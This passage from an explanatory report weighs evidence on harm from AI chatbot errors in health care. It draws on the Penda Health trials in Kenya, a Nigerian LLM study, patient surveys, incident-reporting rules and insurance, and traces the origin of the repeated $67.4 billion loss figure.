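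In October 2025, OpenAI published a figure closer to Anthropic's, estimating that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. The estimate counts people rather than conversations, and it doesn't show whether the chatbot's answers contributed to those signs. OpenAI's factual tests on ChatGPT conversations count false claims but don't measure what users went on to believe.

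### Trials in working clinics

A field trial can compare what happens to people with what would have happened otherwise. The most informative series comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs in the background of the electronic record. When an officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o checks the notes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must open and acknowledge a red alert before going on, but can ignore the advice.

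*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians read the records and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the model.

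A more independent team later ran a randomised trial. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 52 of Penda's officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and followed them for 14 days. Experts then decided which patients' treatment had failed.

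| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failed | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Died or went into hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw treatment failure rate was slightly higher with AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment probably changed the result this much because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool did not reduce treatment failure and that any benefit is probably modest.

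As in the earlier study, the officers' notes clearly improved even though patients did not do measurably better. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found that officers with AI had 74 percent higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71 percent higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan.

A study in Nigeria helps explain the gap. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had community health workers at two clinics examine 660 patients and write a care plan, then revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined the same patients and treated them, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care. The physician then rated the two plans without knowing which was which. (A software error revealed the order for the first few weeks, so the ratings cover only 491 patients.)

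The health workers changed prescriptions for 54 percent of patients and said they found the feedback helpful. Academic physicians who only read the notes also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results. With the model's advice, health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but they added unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones.

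Someone who reads only the record can check whether the plan fits the notes, but not whether the notes describe the patient accurately. Language models are very good at making a plan fit the notes, so estimates that rely on reviewers of records, including the 16 percent in the first Penda study, may be too favourable to AI. The Nigerian study was small, however, and in 77 percent of cases its health workers would normally have referred the patient to a physician.

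Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure the net effect of the tool's right and wrong advice, not the harm from confabulation alone. A clinical officer at Penda told Michigan Public (2026) about a child she would have sent home if AI Consult had not flagged something she had missed. If the tool helped ten such children and harmed nine others, the trial would show one fewer bad outcome.

In a separate analysis by Agweyu's team, experts judged 42 of 1,000 outputs behind red alerts (4.2 percent) to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths) to the tool. By the rule of three, finding no such harm in about 4,700 patients is still compatible with a rate as high as one serious harm per 1,600 patients. Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day, so that rate would mean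 about four serious harms a week.

### Asking people what happened to them

Surveys can cover AI use at home, where nobody runs trials. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 American adults from late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 14 percent said its advice had led them to skip a visit to a health care provider, and 11 percent said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe.

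Gallup estimates that the first figure represents 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. A quarter of adults said they had ever used AI for health information. Even if all of them had done so in the past month, 14 percent of them would be 3.5 percent of all adults, or roughly 9 million people.

Neither figure measures how many people were harmed. Some of the skipped visits may have been unnecessary, and 19 percent of users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. People who recognised advice as unsafe probably didn't follow it, and people who didn't suspect a mistake couldn't have reported it.

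Other surveys give much higher numbers. In an eHealth survey reported in EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* (2026), 37 percent of people who used AI for health said its advice had led them not to get care, while 30 percent said it had led them to get care. *AI Listens Better Than Your Doctor (But Could Make You Feel Worse)* (Martin, 2026) reports a survey by the marketing site Exploding Topics in which 25 percent of users said that following AI health advice had caused a "serious problem". Respondents judged for themselves what counted as serious and whether the advice had caused it. If a quarter of users had been seriously harmed, doctors and hospitals would probably have noticed.

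One Canadian survey result became less precise when it was repeated. The Canadian Medical Association commissioned an online survey of 5,001 people in November 2025. Global News' *Using AI for medical advice can cause you harm, Canadian doctors warn* reports that those who followed advice from AI were five times as likely to report a bad effect on their health. People who are already ill may both follow more advice and have more bad effects, so the advice may not be the cause. Five months later, CP24 (2026) quoted the association's president as saying that people who follow advice from online sources have five times the risk of "reporting self-harm". She probably meant harm to their health, but a reader could easily take it to mean deliberate injury. The statement also no longer mentioned AI.

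Surveys would be more informative if researchers followed up with users. In a 2026 KFF poll, 58 percent of people who had asked AI about their physical health later saw a health care provider. Researchers could ask those providers whether the AI's advice had been right. This would avoid relying on the patient's judgement, although it would leave out the other 42 percent.

### Official reports and insurance

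Mandatory reporting could reveal harms that journalists miss, but it does not cover most chatbot errors. In the United States, medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Whether software is a medical device depends largely on its maker's intended use, so a company that offers a general assistant and tells people not to use it for diagnosis will usually be exempt, even if many users ask about their symptoms.

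The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. This duty is unlikely to have produced much data yet, because it was due to apply only from August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. General chatbots don't automatically count as high-risk. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025, and California's law on frontier AI also requires some reports. Booth notes that only the most serious incidents meet the threshold under the European and Californian laws.

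The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* gives some idea of how much the AI Act's high-risk category would cover. It classifies 35 percent of the incidents in the AI Incident Database as high-risk and 3 percent as involving prohibited uses. A language model made these classifications. In the June pilot, four of the eight models tested agreed with the human reviewers on the level of risk less often than chance would predict.

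Under all these rules, somebody first has to connect the injury with a particular answer, which the doctors in the bromide case could not do.

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate losses from AI errors, but their behaviour suggests that they can't yet do it well. In 2025, some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover companies against losses from underperforming chatbots, through a product from the start-up Armilla. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, meanwhile prepared optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion may mean only that an insurer has too few past claims to set a price, not that the losses are large. Insurance would also cover mainly what companies have to pay, so claims data would leave out harm to patients who never find out that an AI error made them worse.

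### The $67.4 billion figure

An often repeated estimate puts the worldwide cost of confabulation in 2024 at $67.4 billion. Parekh, in *$67.4 Billion in Losses Shows the Cost of Trusting AI Without Oversight*, attributes it to research compiled by the company Four Dots, which in turn attributes it to the website AllAboutAI. Roaming Pigs' *AI Hallucinations in the Enterprise* credits "Nova Spivack's research", but Spivack (2025), in *The Hidden Cost Crisis*, also takes it from AllAboutAI.

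The articles that repeat the figure therefore amount to a single source. None of them explains which companies the figure covers, what counts as a loss or how anyone separated the cost of confabulation from that of other mistakes. Because its method is unknown, the figure should not be used even as a rough estimate, although its three significant digits make it look like a measurement.

A second number seems to have changed meaning as sources repeated it. Four Dots lists 47 percent as the share of executives who use unverified AI content for decisions, and credits the consultancy Deloitte. In the Roaming Pigs article, 47 percent is the share of business users who "made major decisions based on hallucinated content". Unverified content may be correct, so the second claim is far more alarming.

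### Measuring every link in one place

The methods could cover the whole chain if researchers used them together on the same people. This would probably be easiest in a clinic network like Penda's, because the network controls the software, keeps the records and can phone its patients.

| Link in the chain | How to measure it in a clinic network |
|---|---|
| Uses | Log every output from the model |
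| Errors | Have a physician examine a random sample of the patients and judge the advice |
| Errors that go unnoticed and affect care | Compare the care plan before and after the advice |
| Severity | Follow patients up by telephone and through hospital records |
| Harm that would have occurred anyway | Randomly assign some clinicians to work without the model |

The Kenyan and Nigerian studies each did some of this. Agweyu's team found that officers at least partly followed the advice behind red alerts 77 percent of the time. If they followed unsafe advice as often as good advice, then the 4.2 percent of outputs that were unsafe influenced about 3.2 percent of these visits. The researchers could replace this estimate with the true figure by counting how often officers followed the 42 unsafe outputs.

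Reviewing red alerts also can't show what the model failed to mention. If a child has pneumonia and the signal stays green, there is no alert to review. The physicians' sample would have to include green and yellow signals as well.

The trial would also have to be larger. Agweyu's team estimated that the tool prevented about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused. Researchers would need about 11,000 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, and more to allow for similarities among patients of the same officer. Penda's clinics see enough patients for that. Detecting very rare harms would still require a continuous reporting system, because even if the model's advice seriously injured none of 11,000 patients, that would rule out only rates above about 1 in 3,700.
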